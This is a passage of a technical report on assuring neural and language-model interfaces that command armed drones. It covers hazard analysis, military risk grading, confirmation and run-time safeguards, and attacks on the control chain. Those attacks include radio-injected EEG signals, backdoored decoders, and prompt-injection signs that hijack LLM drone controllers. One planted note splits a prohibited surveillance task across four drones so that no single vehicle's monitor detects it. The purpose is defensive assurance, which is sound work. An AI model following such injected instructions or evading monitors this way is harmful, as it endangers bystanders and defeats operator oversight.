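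- The equipment fails. The headset's battery runs out.
- The rule for choosing commands is wrong. The designer gave "hold" the same very high confidence threshold as "engage", so the decoder rejects a slightly noisy signal.
- Another controller sends an unsafe input. Fatigue software has just taken two of the drones away from the operator.
- The controller's picture of the situation is wrong. The interface sent a "hold" earlier, recorded the drones as holding, and now discards the operator's second "hold" as a duplicate.

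The "hold" was discarded on the assumption that an earlier command had worked, which Leveson and Thomas describe as a common flaw. Ramos Silva and Burke's language models made a similar mistake when they treated a drone's acceptance of a movement command as proof that the drone had arrived.

The analyst must also look for cases in which the interface issues the right command and the drones don't carry it out. The message may get lost, or the autopilot may ignore new commands in the last seconds of a dive. Improving the decoder won't help in either case.

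The analyst turns each unsafe action into a requirement that rules it out. Here, the interface must issue "hold" within a stated time of the operator's signal whenever the drones are attacking. The method doesn't supply that time, so engineers have to work it out from the speed of the drones and the distance at which an operator can notice a bystander.

STPA doesn't show how often anything goes wrong. It is a worst-case method, and Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard already exists, which stops a team from dismissing a danger because it trusts a backup. The resulting list is long and isn't ranked by likelihood, so the team still needs measured rates of false activations and missed commands. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe action "provably complete", but that applies only to the kinds, and an analyst will still leave out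 a dangerous situation they never think of.

### Starting from components instead

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is older and works in the other direction. Engineers list the components, ask how each can fail, and trace the effect on the system. Many versions score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

An FMEA for the headset might include an electrode that lifts off the scalp. The channel fills with noise, the decoder rejects the signal, and the drones never receive the "hold" command. The method suits such failures because engineers can wear out a hundred electrodes and count how many fail. Leveson and Thomas accept that its assumptions hold well enough for electromechanical equipment.

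Their objection concerns accidents in which every component does what its designers specified. They describe a Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front, as a test plan required, and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to choose a different missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead. An FMEA that covered only broken parts would not have identified this hazard, because no part was broken.

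Predicted failure rates can also be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose maker expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

The STPA Handbook says that, in every comparison its writers know of, STPA found everything the traditional methods found and more, at much lower cost. They are promoting their own method, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations without giving the figures. A careful FMEA can also list "wrong command" as a failure of the decoder, but it has no routine for asking when a *correct* command would be dangerous. For an interface like this one, STPA should come first because the commands matter so much, and FMEA should follow for the electrodes, batteries and radio.

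### Failures between the person and the machine

Neither method covers in much detail how people react to an AI system that is merely confusing. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, December 2025) presents a method for analysing these reactions. "Left shifting" means analysing them earlier in a project, while the design is still cheap to change.

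The method has five steps. The analyst draws the activities of the person and the machine in parallel lanes, each as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The two cycles often run at very different speeds. The analyst then marks every point where the person or the machine passes something to the other. At each of these points, the analyst applies a general list of possible failures and adapts the relevant ones to the system. Finally, the analyst traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

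The general list comes from two sets of questions. One concerns what people intend to do with the machine's output: use it as the designer meant, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. The other concerns the output itself:

- *Accuracy*: how often is it acceptable?
- *Bias*: do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
- *Variability*: does the same input always produce the same output?
- *Stability*: does a small change in the input change the output a lot?
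- *Uncertainty*: how does the system handle and report confidence?
- *Robustness*: does performance fall off gradually at the edge of the conditions the system was designed for?

Larwood and colleagues examine a hypothetical air traffic control system in which AI recommends where to fit an extra aircraft into the landing sequence. The example was inspired by a December 2023 incident in which an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a controller with a complex and heavy workload missed a chance to land it earlier.

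In the example, the recommendation may keep changing, or the controller may not understand it in time. Larwood and colleagues identify two possible causes of the second problem. The data may be at the edge of the system's normal range, or small changes in the input may change the sequence a lot. They also find that after several confusing recommendations, the controller may stop reading them or may accept them without understanding them. Cruz and colleagues also list operators' distrust among the hazards of missile-defence aids, so the problem isn't limited to airports.

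Suppose an operator controls drones through a decoder, and the decoder's confidence in "hold" hovers around its threshold. The drones stop, start and stop again, and the operator can't tell whether the order got through. Larwood and colleagues mention a standard remedy for this flickering, hysteresis, which uses one threshold to switch on and a lower one to switch off. But the operator may already have learned to send every order three times, and a repeated "engage" could start a second attack.

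Larwood and colleagues say that their questions are not exhaustive and that the method is meant to supplement human factors engineering and system safety work, not replace them. They give no fixed procedure for tracing effects, and they describe checking a system's intended operating conditions as an open research problem. Their example is a demonstration on paper and doesn't test whether a team using the method finds more failures than a team without it, so for now the method is best treated as a good set of prompting questions.

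### How the Pentagon grades the danger

Once a team has a list of hazards, it has to decide how much work each one deserves. American programmes use the Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012). That edition is still in force, with a Change 1 dated 27 September 2023, which GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists as active and most current. According to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024, but an edition F would follow only if the group recommended it and a higher council approved.

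Change 1 added the risk of harm to civilians. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the changes, none of which concerns the severity or software tables. The Pentagon plan behind the update asked for features such as the ability to abort after launch, which is what "hold" does during an attack.

The standard has four grades of severity, based on the worst credible result of an accident:

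| Severity | Injury | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost work day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost work day | Under $100,000 |

Serious environmental damage can also raise the severity grade. This standard defines an accident as unintentional, so a bystander's death counts, but the death of an enemy whom the operator chose to attack doesn't. A false "engage" near people is therefore catastrophic, while a false "survey" over empty ground is negligible because at worst it wrecks a $20,000 drone.

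Severity and probability together determine the level of risk. A catastrophic hazard rates High if the accident is likely to happen at some time in the equipment's life, and Medium even if the chance is below about one in a million. In the earlier "engage" example, the strictest threshold gave one false activation every 28 hours. The risk would be High unless something else stopped nearly all of these activations from hurting anyone. The labels can vary locally. For example, the U.S. Air Force labels the standard's Serious risks as Medium in a supplement for its Arnold Engineering Development Complex.

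Software gets an additional grade, because the Department of Defense considers the probability that a single software function will fail "difficult at best" to determine. That is only partly true of a decoder, since testers can count its errors. But the count holds for the people and conditions in the test, and drift can make it out of date within days. The standard instead combines severity with how much control the software has. This gives a criticality index from 1, which requires the most safety work, to 5, which requires none. For "engage", where the worst result is a death, the categories work out as follows:

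| Software control category | What it could mean for "engage" | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | The decoder's output starts an attack that nothing can stop in time | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | An independent safeguard has time to stop the attack | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | A person must complete the command, and independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 |
| 4. Influential | The software only gives the operator information, and no action is needed to avoid an accident | 3 |
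| 5. No safety impact | The software controls nothing dangerous and gives no safety information | 5 |

If the same decoder sends "engage" straight to the drones, it falls into category 1. If a person must confirm each "engage", the decoder can move to category 3, which changes its index from 1 to 2. Confirmation alone isn't enough, because category 3 also requires redundant, independent safeguards for each hazard. Confirming through the same headset may not be an independent check, since one loose electrode could disturb both signals.

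Index 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. Moving to index 2 removes only the code analysis, which reveals little about a neural network anyway because most of its behaviour depends on numbers learned in training. If the team doesn't do the required work, the software's contribution to risk counts as High for index 1 and Serious for index 2, and someone with the right authority has to accept that risk or pay for the work.

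A change can improve the index without making the system safer. Requiring confirmation for "hold" could also move it from category 1 to category 3, but the operator would then need two successful signals to stop an attack. If the decoder detects each signal 85% of the time and its misses are independent, it detects both on the first try only about 72% of the time.

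## Deliberate interference with the operator's channel

The error rates so far cover only accidental errors. If testers run 10,000 idle windows and never see a false "engage", they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, provided the windows are independent and typical of real use. That bound doesn't apply when an enemy chooses the signals. If one signal in a billion makes the decoder output "engage", random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds that signal can send it at will.

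An attacker can also defeat safeguards that seem independent. A headset and its backup wristband may rarely fail by chance in the same second, but an attacker can disturb both at once.

The risk from an attack depends on how likely someone is to try it and how often it works. Testers can estimate how often it works, but only for attacks they think of. Whether anyone tries depends on what the enemy wants and knows, which can change quickly once an attack has succeeded.

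### Who could interfere, and from where

A threat model states who might attack a system, what access they have, and which parts the analysis trusts. Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, sort attacks on brain implants by access: physical contact, a direct connection such as a paired phone, the same local network, or any network in the world. They model an average patient, whose likely attackers are opportunists with little skill. They concede that the model may not capture threats developed by state-backed attackers, whom an operator of armed drones has to plan for.

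For the four drones, a threat model would include at least these kinds of interference:

| Interference | Access the attacker needs | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| False or replayed signal | Radio range of the headset, or a way into its data stream | The drones get a "return" that the operator never gave |
| Tampered training data | A place in the decoder's supply chain, perhaps months earlier | A hidden trigger turns "hold" into "engage" |
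| Hostile text | Somewhere the drones' cameras look, or a document the orchestrator reads | The orchestrator follows the enemy's instruction |
| Jamming | Radio range of the link | "Hold" never arrives |
| Theft of operator data | Stored recordings or an unprotected link | The enemy learns when the operator tires |
| Capture or coercion | Control of the operator or the headset | A genuine signal serves the enemy |

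### False and replayed signals

An attacker can feed an EEG headset a false signal by radio, without access to its software or data stream. *Brain-Hack* (Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma, 2023) demonstrated this on a research headset, an open-source one and a consumer one, all of which picked up the transmitted signals as if they were brain activity. The attacks made a virtual keyboard type any character the researchers chose, made a meditation program report false states, and crashed a drone. Encrypting the radio link to the drone wouldn't prevent this, because the false signal enters the recording before encryption. However, a military headset could have better shielding, and the attacker would have to stay within range of someone who keeps moving.

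Muscle signals should be harder to fake this way, because they are 100 to 1,000 times stronger than EEG signals. *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks* (2025) nevertheless proposes a radio attack on gesture decoders, assuming the attacker knows the decoder's inner workings. Voice interfaces have a similar weakness. *Invisible Finger* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which researchers used electromagnetic signals to inject sound into microphones and silent commands into smartphone voice assistants.

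The decoder may fail to detect interference. Mezzina, Annese and De Venuto (2021), in *A Cybersecure P300-Based Brain-to-Computer Interface against Noise-Based and Fake P300 Cyberattacks*, simulated fake versions of the P300, the brain response that would select "hold" in the tactile interface. A common type of classifier could not identify them as attacks. A decoder can even assign a high confidence score to a good fake.

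In a replay attack, the attacker records a genuine "engage" signal and plays it back later. Numbering each message lets the drones reject an old one, but it doesn't help if the attacker replays the brain signal into the headset. The tactile interface could partly defend against this by vibrating the spots in a new random order each time. An old recording would then usually point to the wrong spot, unless the attacker can also detect the order.

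### Backdoors in the training data

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns from tampered training data. A decoder with a backdoor works normally until a trigger appears in the signal, then gives the output the attacker chose. Meng, Huang and colleagues first showed this for EEG in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020; published in a journal in 2023).

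They used three public sets of recordings, from 16 people reacting to a spelling program's feedback, 14 people imagining movements, and 8 people watching for a target image. They assumed the attacker could add some samples to the training data without seeing the rest. Their trigger was a regular pulse that looks like ordinary electrical interference.

With the strongest trigger, one neural network misclassified 91% of the feedback trials, 87% of the imagined movements and 98% of the image trials as the attacker wanted. When trained on clean data, the same network did so on less than 1% of the image trials. An older method that doesn't use a neural network did so on only 38% of the imagined movements. The attack still worked when the timing of the trigger varied, so an attacker wouldn't need to know when a trial began.

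The researchers worked entirely with recorded data, adding the pulse to stored signals. On unaltered signals, most of their decoders chose correctly between two options only about 60% to 67% of the time. *Brain-Hack* suggests how a trigger could reach a live headset, but neither team combined the two attacks.

The most important result for assurance is that, without the trigger, a poisoned decoder's accuracy on the image trials was within half a percentage point of the clean version's, so it would pass an acceptance test. The developer of a decoder like Meta's has to trust recordings from thousands of people.

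Most newer defences deal with a different attack, in which someone slightly alters the signal during use. *Tiny noise, big mistakes* had shown that such alterations could make brain-controlled spellers write whatever an attacker wanted. One common remedy, according to *SAFE* (2026), is adversarial training, which adds examples of attacks to the training data. Chowdhury and Hossain (2026), in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, tested a small network on two EEG datasets and found that it withstood altered signals better than three established networks. This is useful, but it doesn't show that a network is free of backdoors, and the tests didn't involve a live operator under attack.

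### Text that gives orders

A language-based orchestrator may read maps, intelligence notes and camera images. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in that material and the model follows it. The attacker can also tamper with the order itself. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes attacks that put text on a sign or label that the robot will read.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested such signs on models that control drones and vehicles. Their attacker can't touch the vehicle or see inside the model, but knows the model's task and standing instructions and can practise on it beforehand. In simulation, the attack succeeded up to 72.8% of the time against a drone choosing where to land and up to 95.5% against a drone tracking an object. On a real robotic vehicle, the best rate was at least 87%. In one driving example, a sign reading "Proceed" failed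 but the same word in different colours worked, so a tester who tried only the first sign would have recorded a pass.

Some published attack success rates come from tests in which the model did not have to read the hostile text from a sign. *When Prompts Control Robots* inserts the text directly into the model's observations and therefore calls its success rates an upper bound.

A hijacked order can be safe to carry out, so a safety check may let it through. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, give the example of a robot with a package for Room 101. A false sign sends it to Room 103, and it gets there without hitting anyone. They propose that the operator digitally sign a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and times. The software also labels each piece of information with its source, so text from a camera can report a closed door but can't change the destination.

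Chepuri and Srivastava tested two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, which followed the injected instruction in 109 of 240 trials. The check rejected all 109 resulting actions. This is not very surprising, because the check is a fixed rule that rejects anything outside the signed mission. The trials involved no robot or simulator. They acknowledge that a signature can't help if the mission is too broad, or if the software records the wrong object before the operator signs.

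An attacker may even be able to get drones to carry out a prohibited task while each one stays within its permissions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of three aircraft and a ground vehicle with real language models as planners. Their orders prohibited compiling a complete intelligence profile of a protected site. A planted note contained instructions to divide the work, so one vehicle collected coordinates, another took pictures, a third gathered communications data and the last mapped the access routes. Each vehicle's own monitor reported no violation, and only a monitor that combined all four reports detected it.

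### Jamming and the price of caution

Jamming can hide an attack as well as block a command. When Kekatos and colleagues disrupted messages in their simulation, an ordinary central monitor sometimes gave a false all-clear. Their own system reported "unknown" when expected evidence was missing. A drone operator's display needs the same rule. If a drone goes silent after a "hold" command, the display must not show it as holding, but should mark its status as unknown.

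It is harder to decide what the drones should do when they lose the link. If they abandon an attack whenever the link drops, the enemy can stop every attack with a jammer. If they carry on, jamming can keep a "hold" command from reaching them. Flying home automatically could lead the enemy to the launch point. Jolivet (2025), in *The Future Interface of Neurotechnologies, Security and Drone Warfare*, points to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable to resist jamming, though this means unrolling a very long cable across a battlefield. The cable does not protect the headset, which can still pick up false signals.

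Running the orchestrator on a remote server adds a second link to protect. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes attackers who alter the robot's sensor data on its way to the model or the model's commands on their way back.

Responding to an attack can harm a mission more than the attack itself. In *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, Homaei, Emami and colleagues (2026) studied drones whose language model reads sensor reports and decides which sensors to visit. With either of two attack detectors, the defence stopped the attacker from controlling the schedule, but it raised the mission's total cost by 79% with one detector and 74% with the other, compared with no defence. A safety check that detected no attacks cut the cost of the attack by 37.5%. An enemy who only wants to keep the drones busy might therefore trigger the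 detectors repeatedly.

### What stolen recordings reveal

Operator data is worth stealing even if the attacker never sends a command. Samso Pericon (2026) warns in *Neuro-Secure Manned-Unmanned Teaming* that logs could reveal when operators tire, what stresses them and how ready a unit is. Jolivet adds that a hacked wearable can reveal its wearer's location, but considers the intelligence value of the biological data unclear for now.

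The evidence that secrets can be read from brain signals is limited. In *Side-channel attacks against the human brain*, Lange, Massart and colleagues (2018) could often recover part of a PIN from EEG, but found it difficult to recover a whole one systematically. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, point out that better decoders may later extract information from a stolen recording that today's can't, so a unit should keep as little data as it can. Encryption is an obvious first step, but Schroder and colleagues cite a survey in which seven leading BCI products didn't support it.

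### The right operator, the wrong command

Authentication checks that people or devices are who or what they claim to be. Brain and muscle signals differ enough between people to help with authentication, and Bagley and colleagues report that muscle signals identified people with high accuracy across several days. A headset could therefore check its wearer continuously, which would catch two soldiers who had swapped equipment. But an operator can't change a stolen brain signal the way they could change a stolen password.

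Even a perfect identity check cannot show that a command reflects what the operator intended. If the decoder mistakes an ear scratch for "engage", the signal still comes from the right person. If an attacker adds a false P300 by radio, the rest of the recording may still match the operator. If someone tampers with the display, the operator may give a genuine order to attack the wrong target.

Coercion is worse, because a captured operator can be forced to give a deliberate, flawless command. A stress detector won't solve this, since combat is stressful too. A secret duress signal might, but a frightened person could forget it or the decoder could miss it. Requiring a second person elsewhere to approve "engage" is more reliable, though it needs time and a working link. A captured headset is easier to deal with, because authorisation can end when it leaves the operator's head and the unit can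 revoke the headset's keys.

### Evidence that would persuade an outsider

An assurance case needs evidence about the device as well as its wearer. Bagley and colleagues recommend that each unit use its own secret key to answer a challenge from the system it connects to, and that it accept only software with a valid signature. Testers should try to connect a counterfeit headset and a revoked one, resend an old message, and install an altered update, recording what the drones do each time. These checks depend on one another, since an attacker with a stolen key may be able to make false software look genuine.

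The developer should be able to say who collected each of the decoder's training recordings, who changed it, and which data produced the exact model in the headset. Digital signatures can show only that nobody altered a file after signing. The file may have been corrupted before then, so someone also has to check how the recordings were made, and perhaps retrain the decoder on data from a separate source.

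People who didn't build the system should attack it. They should report what access they had, how long they tried, and whether they could adapt after seeing the defences. *α³-SecBench* (2026), a test suite for language-model drone agents, limits its attacks to information that an enemy could plausibly reach. This represents a realistic outsider, but the team should also test an insider who knows the decoder. The team can run thousands of attacks on recordings, then should try the most serious ones on the working interface with an operator wearing it. If the team finds nothing, it can conclude only that it failed with the access and time it had, and it can't derive a failure rate from that result.

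Testers should also cut and delay the link at the worst moments, such as just after "engage", and check that an order arriving too late has no effect. Samso Pericon proposes that a failed identity check should suspend a headset's adaptive functions and return control through explicit confirmation, without an abrupt disconnection. Her paper mainly concerns headsets that monitor the operator's state. The four direct commands can't all follow the same rule. If "hold" needs the same proof of identity as "engage", a failed check during an attack leaves the drones attacking. Requiring less proof for "hold" would make it easier for an enemy to stop the drones, but most commanders would probably prefer that to an enemy who can block the order to stop.

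## Safeguards between the decoded command and the action

A false "engage" command harms nobody until the drones act on it, so designers can add safeguards that stop it after the decoder errs. These safeguards check different things and fail in different ways.

| Safeguard | What it looks at | When it lets a command through | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command limits | The command and the phase of the mission | The command is on the list for that phase | The list lacks a command the operator needs, or the software has the phase wrong |
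| Confidence threshold | The decoder's confidence | Confidence exceeds the level for that command | The decoder is confident and wrong |
| Arming step | A switch or a separate gesture | The operator has just armed the system | The operator forgets to disarm it |
| Read-back and confirmation | The operator's answer to a prompt | The operator accepts | The operator accepts without checking |
| Run-time monitor | Position, speed, signal quality | The action breaks no fixed rule | The action is allowed but unintended |
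| Cancellation | A second order from the operator | No cancellation arrives in time | The operator notices too late, or the decoder misses the order |
| Backup control | A button or stick | Always, and it overrides the decoder | The operator can't reach it, or the radio is down |

### What Typhoon pilots can't order by voice

The surest way to stop a decoder from issuing a false "engage" command is to exclude "engage" from the commands it can output. The Eurofighter Typhoon reportedly limits voice control in this way, letting pilots use it for many cockpit functions but not for releasing weapons or for safety-critical tasks such as lowering the landing gear.

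According to Air & Space's *Under the Eurofighter's Hood*, the aircraft's voice system has about 200 words for a couple of dozen functions, such as radar modes and radio frequencies, but pilots don't use it to lower the wheels, drop bombs or fire the gun. SAE International's *Eurofighter Ergonomics* (2001), which draws on an interview with a BAE Systems manager, forecast that such uses were "not likely" three years before the aircraft became operational. Eurofighter's *Technical Guide* (2013) doesn't mention the restriction, and its list of planned improvements includes a larger vocabulary and a wider range of voice control. These accounts are good evidence of the restriction in practice, but they don't establish that it is a permanent rule.

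They don't give a reason for it either, though an early performance target suggests one. Before flight tests began, FlightGlobal reported that the system should recognise more than 95% of speech in the cockpit. A system that met this target could still get some commands wrong, which a pilot can tolerate when setting a radio frequency but not when releasing a bomb.

FlightGlobal also reported that only 25 of the 200 words would be active at a time, which leaves the software fewer words to confuse. The drone software could similarly keep "engage" inactive until the drones are inside an area the commander has approved. But if the software wrongly places the drones outside that area, it will reject a correct order.

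The Typhoon's restriction has a gap because, according to Air & Space, pilots can select targets by voice. If the software selects the wrong aircraft and the pilot then fires by hand, the missile goes to the wrong target even though the trigger worked correctly. The last safeguard is for the pilot to check the display before firing. A drone operator who chose targets by voice and attacked with a button would depend on the same check.

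The restriction is also only a small inconvenience for a Typhoon pilot, because the stick and throttle have 12 buttons each. A soldier holding a rifle has no such controls unless someone adds them. Since "hold" is safety-critical too, a strict copy of the Typhoon's rule would remove it from the headset along with "engage". It makes more sense to let the headset send "hold" but always provide another way to send it.

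Designers will probably want longer lists. Airbus (2025) describes a future fighter cockpit in which the pilot's gestures assign tasks to an unmanned aircraft.

### Asking twice

If "engage" stays on the headset's list, the operator can confirm each "engage" output. In the earlier example, only 4.7% of these outputs are intended, given 98% detection, 2% false activations and one intended "engage" in 1,000 windows.

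Now suppose the drones attack only if a second signal follows, and this signal has the same error rates. If its errors are independent of the first signal's errors, an intended command passes both checks with probability 0.98 × 0.98, and an idle window passes both with probability 0.02 × 0.02:

share intended = (0.98² × 0.001) ÷ (0.98² × 0.001 + 0.02² × 0.999) = 71%

That is a big improvement, but the errors probably aren't independent. A soldier who clenches their jaw while running may disturb both signals. Suppose 10% of false activations have a cause that always triggers the confirmation as well. The other 90% still get a false confirmation 2% of the time. The probability that a false activation passes the second check is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.118, almost six times as high as before:

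share intended = (0.98² × 0.001) ÷ (0.98² × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.118 × 0.999) = 29%

A better second decoder would hardly help. Even one that never produced a false confirmation by chance would raise the share only to 32%, because most of the remaining errors come from the shared cause. A second signal that a clenched jaw can't disturb, such as a finger on a switch, would help more.

An arming step limits the time in which a false "engage" command can take effect. Suppose the operator closes an arming switch for one minute in each hour, and all intended "engage" commands fall within that minute. The decoder is no more accurate, but an error matters in far fewer idle windows.

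| What "engage" requires | Intended commands that pass | False attacks per hour | Share intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 98% | 72 | 4.7% |
| Confirmation, independent errors | 96% | 1.4 | 71% |
| Confirmation, 10% shared causes | 96% | 8.5 | 29% |
| Arming, one signal | 98% | 1.1 | 76% |
| Arming and confirmation, 10% shared causes | 96% | 0.13 | 96% |

The arming figures depend on the switch always working and on the decoder being no worse during the armed minute than at other times, though that minute may be the most stressful of the hour. An operator who forgets to disarm the system loses the benefit of arming and may not notice.

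Confirmation doubles the share of intended commands that fail, from 2% to 4%. It also delays the attack by 1.5 to 2.5 seconds if the operator needs half a second to react to the prompt and the decoder needs one to two seconds to capture a full window. A truck at 50 kilometres an hour covers up to 35 metres in that time.

The designer must also decide how long to wait for an answer. Leaving the prompt open for five one-second windows lets the operator try again, so almost no intended command fails at this step. But it also gives the decoder five chances to produce a false confirmation. Even if the decoder's errors are independent, the share of attacks that are intended falls from 71% to 34%.

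### What the prompt should say

A bare "Confirm?" prompt shows the operator only that the decoder has detected something. With a read-back, the interface repeats the command before carrying it out, so the operator can also catch a substitution, such as "return" in place of "hold".

For a plain-language order, the interface should build the read-back from the final instructions to the vehicles and state which drones, which place, what height above what, and for how long. Repeating the operator's words isn't enough, because the software can convert a correct "20 metres above home" into a height below ground, as happened in Ramos Silva and Burke's code. The fuller read-back takes longer to read, and an operator under fire may not read it.

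Even a good prompt can become less effective with repetition. With one signal and no arming step, the operator would see about 75 "engage" prompts an hour, only three or four of them intended. Many people would start to dismiss the prompts without looking, including some they had intended. Stricter thresholds would reduce false prompts, but if nearly every prompt is correct, the operator may learn to accept them all automatically.

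Habit has the same effect as a shared cause, since in both cases the second signal follows the first without an independent decision. If the operator accepts 10% of false prompts out of habit, the share of attacks that are intended is again about 29%. If the operator accepts half of them, the share is about 9%. If the operator accepts every prompt, it drops to 4.6%, slightly worse than with no confirmation, because the decoder still misses some genuine confirmations. These percentages are invented, and real ones can only come from tests with operators.

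A designer can slow the habit of confirming automatically by requesting confirmation only before irreversible actions. The prompt could also require an answer that changes each time, such as the number beside the target on the display. This makes the operator look at the target, but it takes longer and the decoder could misread the answer.

### A simple component that overrules a complex one

In run-time assurance, a simple component monitors a complex one and overrides it when it is about to break a safety rule. Engineers can't check every output a neural network might produce, but they can thoroughly check a short set of rules. Hobbs, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and Li call this the most likely near-term way to certify advanced control systems in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023).

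Their example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which contains no machine learning and monitors the pilot as the complex component. According to AFRL, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain database to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground. At the last instant before a crash becomes unavoidable, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can then continue flying.

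Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a test team flew 141 hours with about 1,600 automatic recoveries before the system entered service. The F-16 fleet began using it in 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims the system can prevent 98% of these deaths. The 98% figure is the developer's own estimate, and the count of saves doesn't include crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, few safeguards of this kind have such a strong record in service.

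Auto GCAS's designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Preventing collisions is the system's main purpose, but it comes last because pilots switch off a safeguard that keeps interrupting them. In one study that Hobbs and Li cite, a pilot said that a single mistake would probably be enough. Auto GCAS therefore acts only after a pilot would normally have pulled up.

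This delay also means the system doesn't have to work out what the pilot wants. Pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, but almost none intend to hit it. If the pilot hasn't pulled up by the last moment, the system can safely assume that something is wrong.

A similar monitor could keep the four drones above a minimum height, away from one another and out of a helicopter's approach path. It would do so whether the dangerous command came from the decoder, the language model or the operator, and its designers wouldn't need to know how often each is wrong. It would still depend on accurate maps and position data, which jamming can disrupt.

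A monitor can block a command that would fly an aircraft into the ground because operators almost never intend that, but it has no similar test for a false "engage". Suppose the operator has chosen a lawful target inside the approved area, then scratches an ear, and the decoder outputs "engage". The monitor checks the target, the area and the distance to friendly troops, and finds no violation, just as it would for a genuine order. Of the 72 false "engage" outputs an hour, it can block only those that would have broken a rule even if the operator had meant them.

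### GUARDIAN, a monitor for brain signals

A monitor might do better if it also examined the operator's signal. Kim and Parker Jones designed GUARDIAN to do this between an EEG decoder and an assistive robot arm. The decoder identifies four imagined movements, which stand for grasp, release, move and rotate.

GUARDIAN first makes the decoder's probabilities more cautious by blending them with an even split among the four commands. It then halts the robot if any of these conditions holds:

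- The blended probabilities are too evenly spread. The measure, normalised entropy, runs from 0 for certainty to 1 for an even split, and the limit is 0.75.
- Activity between 20 and 45 cycles per second, where muscle noise shows up, averages at least 2.5 standard deviations above the wearer's normal level.
- The most likely command has changed at least three times in the last ten outputs, which cover a tenth of a second.

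If the signal passes, the software turns the command into a plan and checks that the object is within reach, the arm's position is safe and the next step is allowed. These last checks resemble those of Auto GCAS.

Kim and Parker Jones tested GUARDIAN on the recordings of nine people described earlier, so no robot moved and nobody reacted to a halt. The safety rate of 94% to 97% includes correct halts, so the share of commands that got through has to be worked out separately. With the best decoder, about 44 of every 100 intended commands went through correctly, 4 went through as the wrong command and 52 were halted. With the worst, about 26 went through correctly, 2 or 3 went through as the wrong command and 71 were halted. Across the four decoders, 8% to 10% of the commands that got through were wrong.

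Even so, the result would be remarkable, because the worst decoder was barely better than guessing and GUARDIAN apparently picked out nearly all of its correct answers. The paper's other figures make that hard to believe. One decoder was right 31% of the time when its confidence was around 46%, and 35% of the time when its confidence was around 94%. Its confidence was almost no guide to whether it was right, yet low confidence was the main reason for halts.

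The published settings for that decoder don't fit the results either. They give the decoder's probabilities and the even split equal weight. Even if the decoder assigns one command a probability of 100%, the blend gives that command 62.5% and the others 12.5% each. The entropy is then 0.77, above the limit of 0.75, so GUARDIAN should have halted every trial, but the paper reports that it halted 68%. Someone should repeat the test before an assurance case relies on it.

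The test also had no idle windows, so it says little about false activations. Deliberate attacks were outside the study's scope.

Over a 50-minute session in the paper, the best decoder's accuracy fell from 48% to 43%, and the share of trials GUARDIAN halted rose from 49% to 58%. If this trend is real, it matters for "hold" because an operator would have found the interface less and less responsive even as the safety rate rose slightly.

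### What the drones should do when in doubt

GUARDIAN has one safe state, in which the robot stops and waits. This is usually a good choice for an arm reaching for a cup, but an aircraft may not be able to stop and wait. The Typhoon is aerodynamically unstable, so its flight control system can't shut down after a fault. According to Eurofighter's technical guide, it switches automatically through a series of back-up modes.

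Doing nothing can also be fatal when the operator is incapacitated. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit describes a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 under high g-forces. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up without a command from the trainee, whereas a system that waited for one would have let it crash.

The right response for the four drones depends on what they are doing. Before take-off, they can stay on the ground with their weapons disarmed. Over an empty field, they can hold for a minute and then return if no order comes. If they are in a helicopter's approach path, holding is dangerous, so they should fly clear first. A drone with little battery left should land at a place the operator chose beforehand, because if it holds for long it will fall wherever it is.

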